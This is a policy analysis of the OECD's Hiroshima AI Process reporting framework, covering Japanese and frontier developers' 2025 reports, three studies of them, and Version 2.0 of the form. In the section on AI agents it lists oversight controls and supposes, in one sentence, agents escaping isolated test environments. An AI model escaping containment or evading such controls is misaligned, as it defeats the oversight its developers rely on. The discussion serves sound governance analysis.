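The third aim, to offer an alternative to binding rules, rests more on inference. The code is voluntary, and a public questionnaire lets a government show that it is acting without creating a regulator. That fits Japan's approach at home. But Japanese companies still face binding rules elsewhere. SoftBank classifies its risks using categories from the EU's AI Act, and NTT updates its policy to keep up with that law.

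### The link to Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament enacted the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, about six weeks after the OECD's first deadline. The law is mainly meant to encourage the development and use of AI, and it sets no fines for companies that ignore its principles. It also requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. The Hiroshima code is an obvious candidate, since Japan helped to write it.

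*Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), Tokyo College's flyer for its handbook, tells companies that the framework "aligns with Japan's AI Promotion Act". The flyer does not cite a section of the Act or claim that a report fulfils any duty under it. Given the OECD's warning about other frameworks, a Japanese company would be unwise to treat its report as proof that it follows the Act.

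The seven reports date from April 2025, before the law existed. Most of them refer instead to the AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary document from Japan's communications and economy ministries. Preferred Networks mentions these guidelines in eight of its answers and uses them to classify risks, choose metrics and write internal rules. NTT, KDDI, SoftBank and Rakuten also cite them, although KDDI credits the education ministry instead of the economy ministry.

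The reports show the ministries that large companies have at least built the ministries' guidelines into their paperwork. But a company can base its rules on the guidelines and still be only "considering" red-teaming, as Preferred Networks was. If officials want later guidance under the Act to change how companies test models, they may need to name specific tests.

### What Tokyo learned

The reports gave the Japanese government little new information about American developers. Japanese officials received the same public texts as everyone else, even though Japan had hosted the summit where the process began. Anthropic's report mostly referred readers to the company's website, and OpenAI's most important warning about biological weapons was in a system card rather than its report.

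Japan's AI Safety Institute later signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which at least give it a direct contact at each company. Japan's role in the Hiroshima process may have made those agreements easier to reach, but the dates alone do not show that. Signing the memoranda did not require reading the reports.

The Japanese government learned more about its own industry. The reports put the practices of nine companies in one place and reveal some definite gaps, such as the missing reward programmes and KDDI's reliance on interviews. They also show how much companies are willing to disclose. NEC keeps its AI governance rules confidential, and Rakuten says it will release documents on its systems' capabilities and limits to comply with the law. A voluntary request may therefore not be enough for officials who want those documents sooner.

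But many of these companies were already talking to the government. Preferred Networks says it sits on groups run by the economy ministry, the Digital Agency, the Cabinet Office and the communications ministry, including a group on the reporting framework itself. Rakuten exchanges information with the AI Safety Institute, and Fujitsu draws on the institute's expertise. An official in a working group with these companies could have asked them about red-teaming and pressed for a clearer answer.

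The communications ministry's page on the framework mentions the first 19 reports and the benefits that participants described. It does not mention the government using the reports, for example to draft guidance or choose a supplier. Officials may still have read them for such purposes, since ministries rarely list everything they consult.

The government is also a customer of one of the companies, Preferred Networks. The company announced in *PFN's PLaMo Translate to Be Adopted by Japan's Government AI Project "Gennai"* (2025) that the Digital Agency would use its translation model from December 2025, and that the agency planned to offer the wider Gennai system to other ministries. Preferred Networks had told the OECD that it discloses test results only when a contract requires it, so the Digital Agency can require disclosure in its contract.

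## What three studies of the first round found

All three studies of the first round found that the reports are hard to compare, and that companies said writing them had been useful. None measured whether any government had used the reports. In July 2025, Ema and colleagues, a team led from the University of Tokyo, published a study based on interviews with people at companies that had reported. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025). In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, combined a review of the reports with a survey and interviews.

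### Design and limits of the studies

| Study | Material | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ema and colleagues, July 2025 | Interviews at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, and one meeting | Only large Japanese and American companies; no counts of answers |
| Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025 | 20 reports | Relies on what the organisations wrote about themselves |
| Bogen and colleagues, January 2026 | 24 reports, 110 survey responses, and interviews | The survey used a convenience sample |

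The Tokyo team contacted all 19 organisations that had reported by the end of April 2025. Seven Japanese companies agreed to an interview, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The eight it could not interview included Anthropic, whose report consisted mostly of links, and all five organisations with fewer than 250 employees. The interviews therefore provide little evidence of how small organisations experienced the form.

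The team interviewed each company online for about 30 to 45 minutes. Sometimes several companies shared a session, which may have made people less candid, and the team did not always get through its questions. The interviewees spoke as individuals and on condition of anonymity. On 3 June, most of them met the researchers again in Tokyo, with Japanese officials and academics. The team calls its findings preliminary and attributes them to "some" or "many" interviewees, so readers cannot tell how many companies held each view.

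The OECD had the advantage of also reading small organisations' reports, but it was studying its own project. Its page on the framework implies that the study covered all 25 first-round reports, although the abstract gives the number as 20. Some organisations, such as Hitachi and ABEJA, reported only after the study came out.

Bogen and colleagues tried to reach people whom the other two studies had left out, including policymakers, civil society organisations, and companies that knew the framework but had not reported. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so this convenience sample may not represent everyone who works on AI. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The share in the wider AI community could well be lower,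 since people who know a scheme are more likely to answer questions about it. Bogen and colleagues do not say how many interviews they held.

### Five audiences, and a good deal of old material

The people who wrote the reports had different readers in mind. Ema and colleagues identify five audiences:

- international bodies, to which companies wanted to show that they follow global norms
- governments and regulators
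- business customers and technical partners, who want details for contracts and purchases
- the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs
- the company's own employees

The intended audience explains some of the differences between the reports. A company that writes for customers has little reason to discuss biological weapons, and one that writes for the public may leave out technical details that a security agency needs. Companies that wrote for governments hoped, among other things, to influence regulation and to show that they were ready for future oversight, so officials should expect those reports to make a case for the company.

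Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation state its main audience at the start of its report. This would take almost no effort, and an official could quickly see whether a report was worth reading closely.

Some interviewees had answered mainly by reorganising public information, while others had to collect data inside the company and prepare new documents. These accounts, from the people who wrote the reports, support what a comparison of OpenAI's report with its earlier publications suggests. The researchers do not say how many companies fell into each group, or whether the newly collected data appeared in the published answers.

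*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, a later guide for companies by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), includes an unusually frank account from KDDI of how it prepared its answers. The company gave the OECD's questions to a generative AI model, which produced first drafts from public sources "within seconds". Employees then checked the text, consulted other departments and obtained executive approval. KDDI says this avoided problems with confidentiality, which is plausible because the drafts drew only on public information. It also means that any information not already public had to be added later.

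### The OECD's findings by theme

The OECD organized its analysis by the seven sections of its reporting form. The table combines findings from the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarizes the September study, and its earlier article *Shaping trustworthy AI*, which covers the first 19 reports.

| Theme | What organisations reported |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Many use red-teaming and AI tools that test other AI systems. Developers of highly capable models set thresholds for extra safeguards. |
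| Managing risks and security | All describe several layers of protection, such as secure test environments and continuous monitoring. A few consider the security of future, more general AI. |
| Transparency | Companies that serve consumers often publish documents about their models. Those that serve businesses tend to inform clients privately. Disclosure of training data is inconsistent. |
| Governance and incidents | Most include AI in their general risk management or have separate rules for it. Some boards of directors oversee it. |
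| Content authentication | Many tell users when they are dealing with AI. Few have adopted watermarks or similar tools. |
| Safety research | Work covers cybersecurity, bias and fairness, often with universities or governments. |
| Human and global interests | Projects include diagnosing tuberculosis, teaching digital skills and running data centres on renewable energy. |

Large companies wrote more about risks to society as a whole, such as widespread bias or large-scale misuse, and described more advanced ways of evaluating them. Smaller organisations concentrated on risks in their own sector. Few organisations had adopted watermarks or similar tools, and those that had were mostly large technology companies. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports that smaller developers also shared risk information directly in client contracts. A government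 that is not a client would not receive that information, and the public report would not replace it.

The comparison by size depends on very few small organisations. Bogen and colleagues classified only five of the 20 as having fewer than 250 employees, and one of those was a school. Large companies also have more staff to describe what they do, so part of the difference may come from how well organisations described their practices.

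The OECD's descriptions of trends have weaker support. In its summary, the OECD says that efforts on governance and incident management are "expanding" and that investment in safety research is "growing". A company can report that its own budget went up, but researchers have no earlier round of reports to compare with this one. The OECD went further in its press release, saying that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. The Secretariat had not verified the reports, so they show only that developers said they were taking such steps.

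Even so, an official can use the study to see which practices are common enough to expect from a supplier. If nearly every organisation reports a secure test environment, the official can reasonably ask a company without one to explain why.

### What Bogen and colleagues found in 24 reports

Bogen and colleagues were more critical of the reports' contents. The reports range from 9 to 60 pages, and half of those listed in their annex have 17 pages or fewer. Length is a poor guide to relevance. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, yet its 43-page report is the second longest, after Microsoft's. The shortest came from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, which used it to outline the advice it gives clients.

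The organisations also differed in what they covered and the role they wrote from. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company-wide policies with documentation of specific models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), while the other ten combined the two roles or took another approach. Answers to the same question may therefore concern a single chatbot in one report and the work of thousands of employees in another.

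#### Links

About a third of the reports used links extensively. Some organisations answered the question and added a link for more detail, which is helpful. Others used a link in place of an answer, as Anthropic did in most of its report. Still others wrote nearly everything in the report itself. Large companies with many public documents tended to link more, while smaller companies tended to answer directly.

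Bogen and colleagues recognise that it is convenient to maintain one set of documents. They still recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy text from elsewhere, and briefly explain what each link contains.

About a third of the organisations referred readers to their earlier answers instead of answering each question separately, partly because many of the form's questions overlapped.

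#### Missing numbers and unclear tenses

Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates or benchmark results. A reader can learn that a company tests its chatbot for dangerous advice but not how often the chatbot gives it. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions, many of which an organisation can answer by confirming that it does something, without explaining how. For example, companies typically confirmed that they had policies on privacy but gave little detail on how they remove personal information from training data or stop a model from revealing it.

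Most organisations also failed to separate what they already did from what they were testing or planning. For example, "Our process includes review by outside experts" could describe a practice of several years, a trial with one product or an intention for next year. An official who cannot tell which is meant might choose a supplier for a safeguard that does not exist yet. In their handbook, Ema and colleagues recommend labelling each measure as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented. Any organisation could do this without disclosing a secret, and the labels would make exaggerations easier to challenge.

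#### Less detail from the most scrutinised companies

Developers of foundation models relied heavily on their own published documents and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail where they could give more, and "curate transparency" through documents they control.

The evidence for this is thin. Few frontier developers reported, and OpenAI and Google relied on links far less than Anthropic did. The study also does not measure scrutiny or test other explanations. For example, a frontier developer may give short answers because it has already published long documents about its models. If the claim is true, it would be bad for governments without a frontier developer, because the companies they most need to hear from would be the least forthcoming.

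Telecommunications operators and IT service companies described committees, legal reviews and security procedures methodically but wrote little about dangers specific to AI, such as those of frontier models. Some small companies mixed useful material with advertising.

### Flexibility and comparability

The form sets no length and lets each organisation decide what to cover. Defenders of this flexibility argue that it widens participation. According to Ema and colleagues, some interviewees valued the broad meaning of "advanced AI systems" because it could include small language models and applications that combine a model with a company's documents. A stricter definition might have excluded most of the Japanese companies. Many questions about training do not apply to a company that only uses other developers' models, and forcing it to answer them would produce empty or misleading text.

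Flexibility can also discourage organisations from reporting. Many interviewees did not understand the purpose of some questions or know how much detail to give. Bogen and colleagues heard that companies had to spend time deciding what to include and how to present it, and that this could put some off. Small companies are particularly likely to struggle because they have fewer staff and less knowledge of policy. Some specialised firms thought the scheme was only for foundation model developers.

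More flexibility therefore does not always increase participation. A company that knew which 15 questions applied to it might find a stricter form easier to complete than a vague one with 39. Bogen and colleagues recommend a mix of structured and open questions, different guidance for developers and deployers, and a few follow-up questions that call for specific answers, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations. A ministry could use those answers when choosing a supplier.

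The Tokyo team's proposals changed somewhat over the year. In July 2025, it advised against altering the questionnaire to suit different purposes or audiences, because this could make it less flexible and coherent. By November, in its handbook, the team suggested separate templates for developers and service providers, or a form with common and optional parts. This is compatible with the July advice, since a company's role is different from its audience. In a case study for the handbook, Microsoft also called for separate modules for different roles. The OECD took up the idea of adapting the form to more kinds of organisation in Version 2.0.

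Researchers can also make reports more comparable by coding them after publication. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies against a fixed list of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in their sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system's goals conflict with those of people. A company may be addressing a risk that its documents don't mention, and the sample leaves out several leading developers that are not publicly traded. But with a similar coding of the OECD reports, a ministry could have seen in one table which companies mention biological weapons.

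### The dispute over ranking

The strongest disagreement of the first round arose at the Tokyo meeting in June 2025. Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The discussion took place under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they hear but not to reveal who said it, so the public does not know which organisations objected. Most of the interviewees attended, so companies that would have appeared in such a ranking were well represented.

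The Tokyo team and the OECD report three main arguments against ranking companies. The first is that companies would stop taking part, since reporting is voluntary and they could avoid a low rank by not reporting. The second is that a ranking would penalise honesty. Preferred Networks admitted that it was still only considering red-teaming for its language models, and a scorer might give it fewer points than a company that wrote something confident but empty.

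The third argument relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. If a ranking gave points for each outside tester a company named, companies would have a reason to name many testers and little reason to give any of them enough time. Ema and colleagues add that a single scale would ignore differences between industries and cultures.

These arguments work best against a simple overall score. Someone could instead score answers on how specific they are, which would place Preferred Networks' admission above an empty assurance. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a company with strong practices gains little reputation from its report if readers cannot distinguish it from weaker competitors. Although a ranking may deter bad companies from reporting, the lack of any comparison may therefore deter good ones. They also note that companies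 may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices, so the objectors have an interest in the outcome.

Nobody has tested how many companies would decline to take part if they were ranked. Anthropic answered the Future of Life Institute's survey even though it leads to a grade, but the institute can also grade companies that don't reply, so they can't avoid a grade by staying silent. The OECD's scheme depends on companies volunteering information, so it is more reasonable to fear that a ranking would make them stop taking part.

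Accounts of the dispute also differ on how widespread the objection was. Ema and colleagues wrote that "some participants" at the meeting objected. The OECD summary claims "broad agreement" that transparency should not become a competitive ranking, but does not say how many of the 20 organisations had expressed a view. The reports are public, so an outside body may rank them without the organisations' agreement.

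### What companies gained from writing the reports

Companies told all three groups of researchers that preparing a report had helped them internally. To complete the form, legal, technical and management staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. They sometimes discovered that a written policy did not match what employees did. Several Japanese companies found this coordination difficult.

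The case studies in Ema and colleagues' handbook give more detail:

- Preferred Networks says its sales teams gained clear material for explaining the company's AI governance to clients.
- Rakuten says the people involved developed a shared vocabulary.
- SoftBank says it improved its ethics education and refined its operating rules for generative AI.
- Microsoft says it created processes that it can reuse for other transparency reports.

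Of these claims, only SoftBank's mentions a change in rules, and the company does not say which rule it changed. The handbook is meant to encourage more companies to report, so it was unlikely to include one that found reporting a waste of time. None of the studies compared a company's practices before and after it reported.

Bogen and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect. Their survey asked reporting organisations whether the process had helped change their internal policies, and they could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". The study does not include the tally, which would have been more informative than another general statement about better coordination.

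If the benefits are real, they strengthen the case for the scheme. A company that finds it has no one in charge of reporting incidents may appoint someone, and users abroad would benefit even if no foreign official read the report. But a company could get most of the benefit without publishing anything.

### Ties to the reporting companies

All the researchers had some connection to the companies or the scheme. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to the Brookings Institution. Bogen and colleagues disclose this and say the donations did not influence their findings. One of the ten authors, Joshua Meltzer, worked on the study at Brookings but had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. Another, Karen Kornbluh, is a former US ambassador to the OECD.

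The authors also thank Amanda Craig for feedback. She is probably the Microsoft policy director whom the OECD quoted praising the framework in its press release. She also appears to have written Microsoft's case study in the Tokyo handbook with three others. The Tokyo team wrote the handbook with support from the OECD, Japanese ministries and companies that had reported. The team lists the employees who commented on it.

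Such ties are common in a small field, and researchers could hardly have learned how companies filled in the form without talking to them. The Brookings study criticised the reports despite its donors. The ties matter most for claims no outsider can check, particularly about internal benefits and the harm a ranking would do. The evidence on both points comes almost entirely from companies that want the scheme to stay easy.

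### What no study measured

None of the studies systematically checked whether the statements in the reports were true. They also did not compare each report with what the company had already published, so they don't show how much of the material was new. The Tokyo interviews suggest that some companies' reports contained little new material, but give no figure.

No one measured whether reporting made AI systems safer, either. Researchers have tried to measure the effects of other kinds of disclosure. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies after they were required to publish them. That rule was mandatory and emissions are easier to count than AI risks, so the result may not apply to a voluntary questionnaire.

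The largest gap concerns how governments use the reports. Bogen and colleagues included policymakers in their survey but asked about only two uses of other organisations' reports, improving internal policies and choosing partners. A policymaker could have mentioned drafting a law or preparing for an emergency in an open answer, but the study includes no such example. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments consider reports when they buy AI systems or award funding, and say developers would benefit from knowing "whether and how policymakers may use their responses".

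The Tokyo handbook sounds more certain, stating that policymakers use the reports to understand how companies manage risk and that what they learn helps shape new rules. But it doesn't name any ministry that has used the reports this way or any rule that resulted. Japanese officials attended the team's June meeting, and governments elsewhere may have read the reports without telling anyone. To find out, a researcher would have to ask officials in countries such as Kenya or Norway which reports they had read, what they were trying to decide, and whether an answer in the reports had changed the decision.

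## Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, combining checkboxes with written answers. The OECD now asks frontier developers more about who decides on a release and how they control AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. It still does not ask for test results or the number of incidents, or check whether the answers are true. By 30 November 2026, it had listed 35 reports for the year, compared with 25 for 2025. Most of the newcomers are not known for training large models.

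### One form for three kinds of organisation

Organisations could join a pilot of the new form in March 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page. The OECD (2026) reported in its launch notice that participants came from seven countries. Microsoft said it had contributed to an informal task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia. At least one large company therefore helped to shape the questions it would later answer, as had also happened with Version 1.

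In its press release, the OECD (2026) said the revision would extend the framework "beyond large model developers", with a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms. This is a reasonable aim for a scheme meant to spread good practice. It is less useful to a government with no frontier developer in its country, because such a government mainly needs better answers from a few very large companies.

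An organisation now starts by choosing one or more roles. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, model developers design and train models, application developers build products or services on top of models, and deployers put AI systems to use. The organisation may also state its size.

The OECD then labels each question with the roles it recommends the question for. Of the 31 numbered questions, 21 carry all three labels, and only one, on training data, is for model developers alone. The OECD recommends 30 of the questions for a small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, and 22 for a deployer.

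The OECD recommends question 3, on exchanging reports of incidents and vulnerabilities with outsiders, to both kinds of developer but not to deployers. This is hard to understand, because a hospital or railway that uses an AI system may be the first to see it fail. The OECD does recommend other questions to deployers, on how they use incident reports and keep records of incidents.

The form is also not much shorter. Version 1 had 39 questions, while Version 2.0 has 31 with 43 lettered follow-ups, some of which apply only after a particular answer. It is probably still easier to fill in, because every question except number 7 includes boxes or fixed choices. Some questions also have a "Not applicable" option, which a company that only uses AI can choose.

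The boxes should make reports easier to compare. Difficulty comparing them was a main complaint in the studies of the first round. A researcher can count how many organisations ticked a box without interpreting 35 written answers. But a tick gives no detail, and organisations may understand the same box differently. In 2025, for example, NEC counted testing by another NEC group company as independent. It could tick "Independent third-party red teaming" on that basis, because the OECD doesn't define "independent".

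After most questions, new fields let organisations list the tools and metrics they use, either by choosing from the OECD.AI Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or by proposing additions to it. A named tool is at least specific, and a government might be able to try it on a system it wants to buy. But the OECD does not ask what the tool found, and a company can list a product that it sells. Each organisation can also choose its own measures, and Microsoft argues that nobody can properly assess progress if each organisation measures AI risks differently, according to IT Brief Australia.

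Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published a guide for newcomers, in Japanese, with advice on each question and a glossary. The OECD has added some definitions to the form itself, including those of the three roles, red-teaming and AI agents.

### Three questions in their old and new wording

The table paraphrases three questions from the OECD's first form and their nearest equivalents in the new one.

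| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | 1a. How do you define or classify risks, "such as unreasonable risks"? | 1. Boxes, including one for safeguards tied to dangerous capabilities. 1A. At what thresholds do severe risks become "unreasonable"? |
| Release | 1c. How do you test whether a system is fit to leave development? | 2. Boxes for 17 ways of finding and evaluating risks. 2.A. Who has "decision authority", and what evidence, approvals and safeguards do you require? |
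| Model weights | 2g. How do you limit access to weights, including unreleased ones? How often do you review security? | 11.C. Boxes for access limits, secure storage and other measures. 11.E. What are your main security measures, and which are for particularly sensitive assets? |

#### Severe risks

Question 1 of the new form lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy as examples of capabilities for which a company might set thresholds. Version 1 mentioned none of them. If a company has no such thresholds, the gap in its answer is now visible.

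Question 1A is also more precise than its predecessor, since a threshold is more definite than a classification. However, an organisation without formal thresholds may simply describe its policies or decision-making instead. The OECD also invites, but does not require, examples of situations in which an organisation's own systems could pose an intolerable risk.

A frontier developer could answer 1A fully by copying the thresholds from its published safety framework. As in 2025, it would not have to reveal whether any of its models had reached one.

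#### Release decisions

Question 2.A is the biggest improvement for an official who wants to understand a company's risk practices. In 2025, a company could describe its red-teaming at length without saying who could hold back a model. The OECD now asks who has that authority, what evidence they need and who has to sign off. In question 21.A, it also asks which bodies only advise and which decide. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a question of this kind.

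Companies could still answer with little detail. A company could write, "Senior management decides, on the basis of our safety framework," which only loosely identifies the decision-maker and doesn't give the test result that would make management say no. The OECD also asks for a brief description, which may discourage companies from giving examples.

The OECD asks in question 2 whether national AI safety or security institutes are involved in testing, but not which ones. A country without its own institute could have used a foreign institute's name to contact it about its findings.

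#### Model weights

The new form covers security in more detail in some places and less in others. In version 1, companies reported only whether they had a programme to detect insider threats. The new form has separate boxes for vetting staff, watching for suspicious activity, training and escalating concerns. The boxes on model weights include secure storage, access logs and special security hardware.

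The OECD dropped the question on how often an organisation reviews its security measures, although that question had drawn some of the most definite answers of the first round. The nearest equivalent is now a box for reviewing them "regularly". Question 7A does ask how often an organisation reviews its risk management in general, so a careful company may still give a figure.

The OECD also removed the word "unreleased" from the question on weights. No other question in Version 1 mentioned unreleased models, so the new form doesn't mention them at all. A government worried about theft has good reason to care about these models, because they may be more capable than any on the market.

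### AI agents

Version 1 did not mention agents. In question 14 of the new form, the OECD asks whether an organisation develops or deploys systems that can plan, act or use tools autonomously. Those that do must choose from a list of controls:

- limits on what an agent can do, such as the tools and files it may use
- human approval of sensitive actions, or a way to interrupt the agent
- monitoring for unusual behaviour
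- records of the agent's actions
- "Not currently implemented"

The last option is useful because it lets an organisation admit a gap without having to explain it. Few companies admitted gaps unprompted in 2025.

Several other questions also cover agents. Organisations can report that they assess the risks of several agents interacting, and must then explain how they monitor their own agents' dealings with others. They can also report emergency controls that revoke an agent's permissions after release, and whether they tell users when a system acts on their behalf, for example by buying something or sending a message. A tax office considering an agent to update its records could use these items as a checklist for suppliers.

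The OECD asks developers which controls they have, but not whether those controls have worked. This matters most for frontier developers, which test agents before anyone else can use them. In question 8, a developer can tick boxes for isolated test environments and restrictions on internet access. If its agents had escaped from such an environment in July, it could still truthfully tick the same boxes in September. No question specifically covers a developer's internal use of agents, for example to write code or carry out research.

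### Incidents, documents and other changes

The OECD now gives organisations more ways to describe how they share information about incidents, but the answers could be harder to interpret. Version 1 asked whether an organisation reported incident-related information publicly. In Version 2.0, "Publicly" is one of the boxes in a question about how an organisation shares "relevant information as appropriate". A company that publishes security advice could tick that box even if it keeps its incidents private.

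In a new table, organisations tick whether each of 12 groups, including public authorities, researchers and the general public, always or only sometimes has access to reporting mechanisms. The entry for public authorities does not distinguish between countries, so a company that deals only with the US government could give the same answer as one that would warn any affected government. The OECD also asks how an organisation decides when to give access, and a good answer could make clear which of these the company would do. As in 2025, no question covers the incidents themselves.

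The OECD has brought back the checkboxes on published documentation from its 2024 pilot. Readers will be able to see whether a company claims to publish red-teaming results or known limitations, and the OECD asks for links to them. However, the question covers "any of your AI products", so a developer that published test results for one model and nothing for nine others could tick the box. Organisations can also state that they update their documents "at or before major product releases". Readers can check this against release dates, although the company decides which releases are major.

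The question on training data has improved. A bare "yes" used to be enough, but an organisation must now say how it provides information about its data sources and link to whatever is public.

Two additions could be particularly useful outside the countries that lead in AI. Both come from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which call on organisations to test models in more languages and publish statistics on how people use AI. In question 2, companies can report that they work with local groups to evaluate models in under-represented languages, and they have space to give details. An official in Kenya might learn from the answer whether anyone has tested a model in Swahili. In question 20, the OECD asks whether companies publish usage data by occupation, region, sector and country. If they do, a labour ministry could see which jobs in its country already involve the model.

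Some of the code's concerns are less prominent in Version 2.0. The OECD replaced the words "bias", "discrimination" and "disinformation", which were all in Version 1, with "fairness", "representativeness" and "information integrity". These terms are broad enough to cover the same problems, but a company can now discuss the quality of its data without mentioning a test for bias.

The copyright question has a stranger weakness in its list of safeguards for lawful data use. Organisations can tick that their training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, or that they clean the data in a "transformative" process. These phrases are closer to legal arguments for training on copyrighted works than to protections for copyright owners, such as a newspaper in a small country, which would gain nothing from either.

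The OECD also missed a chance to learn which models its new participants depend on. In several security questions, organisations can tick that they have delegated responsibility to "model or infrastructure providers", but they don't have to name them. Many governments would like to know how many domestic companies rely on the same American developer, and the OECD is well placed to find out because its scheme is meant to attract small application firms.

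### More questions for frontier developers, but no more checks

On balance, the OECD now asks more of frontier developers than it did in 2025. The main improvements are in the questions about risk practices, which cover thresholds, decision-making authority and controls on agents, all of which a ministry can compare between suppliers. The questions still elicit little information about capabilities, and those about incidents have changed mostly in format. A reluctant company can still tick many boxes and write very little, but it cannot avoid specific subjects as easily as before.

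According to the OECD's page about the pilot, the checks are the same as before and still do not cover the substance of the answers. In the disclaimer above the list of reports, the OECD says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication. The new form has no question about independent audits of the report, which Bogen and colleagues had recommended.

### The 35 reports

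The table shows the organisations on the OECD's list for 2026, as it stood on 30 November.

| Country | Reports | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, RATP, Zaion |
| Japan | 8 | Cognisant, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Ubie |
| United States | 7 | Anthropic, Felaris Global, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, SUHUL, and one entry without a name |
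| Canada | 4 | Cohere, League, OpenText, TELUS |
| South Korea | 2 | By My Side Labs, Fayston Preparatory School |
| Germany | 1 | Data Privacy and AI |
| India | 1 | Infosys |
| Luxembourg | 1 | Criteo |
| Romania | 1 | MGOIT |

The unnamed American entry is very probably Google's. The 2025 part of the list has a similar blank, dated 18 April, the date of Google's first report. In a press release, the OECD (2025) also named Google as a first-round participant. The same fault seems to affect the table of pledges from May 2026, which is missing a cell between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would come alphabetically.

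Counting Google, 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, and 19 others reported for the first time. The frontier developers are the same as in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI and, probably, Google. Cohere, a Canadian company that trains language models, is the best-known model developer among the newcomers, which also include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and the advertising company Criteo.

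All ten French organisations were new, since France had no reports in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched the new form in Paris, which probably helped with recruitment. Italy held the presidency when the OECD designed the framework, but no organisation listed under Italy has reported in either year. The United Kingdom has no reports either, although Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London.

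Thirty-one of the 35 reports on the list have the same publication date, 2 October 2026. Sixteen of those, including Anthropic's and the probable Google report, cover the second quarter, which ended on 30 June. If the dates are right, readers waited just over three months after the quarter ended to see these reports. But the OECD may have published some of them earlier, and the date may only record a change to the website.

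The list does not show which version of the form each organisation used. Version 1 was still in use for most of the second quarter, so some of those 16 reports may use it.

### Pledges and absentees

The OECD announced in May that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report with Version 2.0. The table in its launch notice lists 55 names, not counting the missing cell. Six months later, 20 of the 55 had a report on the list, or 21 of 56 if Google is included. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies that had pledged at the launch reported within three months. Pledges now seem less likely to lead to reports, perhaps because the OECD gathered many more pledges from small firms.

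Three of the missing names matter more than most:

- Amazon pledged at both launches. Its only report dates from 31 October 2025.
- Mistral AI, the French model developer, helped to design Version 1 but has not reported in either year. France therefore has the most reports of any country in 2026 but none from its best-known developer of language models.
- SoftBank reported in April 2025 and pledged again, but had no second report.

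They may still report. Other large names that had pledged and not reported include Capgemini, Sopra Steria and Zalando.

Fourteen organisations, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, reported without having a published pledge. The pledges are therefore a poor guide to which organisations reported and which did not.

By 30 November, nine organisations from the first round had missed the 12-month deadline for a new report: ABEJA, Amazon, the Danish company Milestone, TELUS Digital, SoftBank, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks, AI21 and West Lake. TELUS Digital may consider itself covered by TELUS, which did report. The old reports of all nine were still on the list.

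Neither Meta nor xAI, which makes the Grok models, appears among the reports of either year or the named pledges. Both are American and could take part, and Meta sat on the task force for Version 1. Officials who want to know how either company handles risk have to rely on its own publications and on outside testers.

Chinese developers are also missing, probably because they are not eligible to report. China is not an OECD member and does not appear to meet either of the alternative conditions for eligibility. Improving the form will therefore not help governments that use Chinese models learn about their developers.

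### Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere

The texts of the 2026 reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere were unavailable for comparison, so it is unknown whether the companies wrote more than in 2025, which models they named, or what they said about agents or the year's incidents. The new form still shows where the most informative differences would be.

Anthropic has the most room for improvement. In 2025, it answered 33 of 39 questions only by referring readers to its Transparency Hub. Version 2.0 includes tick boxes, which can't be answered with a link, so if Anthropic used it, its second report must contain more direct answers than its first. Anthropic could still write "please see our Hub" in the description fields, and the Secretariat would accept this if the link worked.

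Such links would be easy to supply. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Hub page, *Voluntary Commitments*, describes the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. A link to this framework would be more dependable than the 2025 links because the company has legal reasons to keep the document accurate.

An official who opens the reports could start with the questions below.

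| Company | What was missing in 2025 | Where to look in a Version 2.0 report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any direct statement on how it protects model weights | 11.C and 11.E |
| Anthropic | Who can stop a release | 2.A and 21.A |
| OpenAI | The "defined risk thresholds" it mentioned but did not give | 1A |
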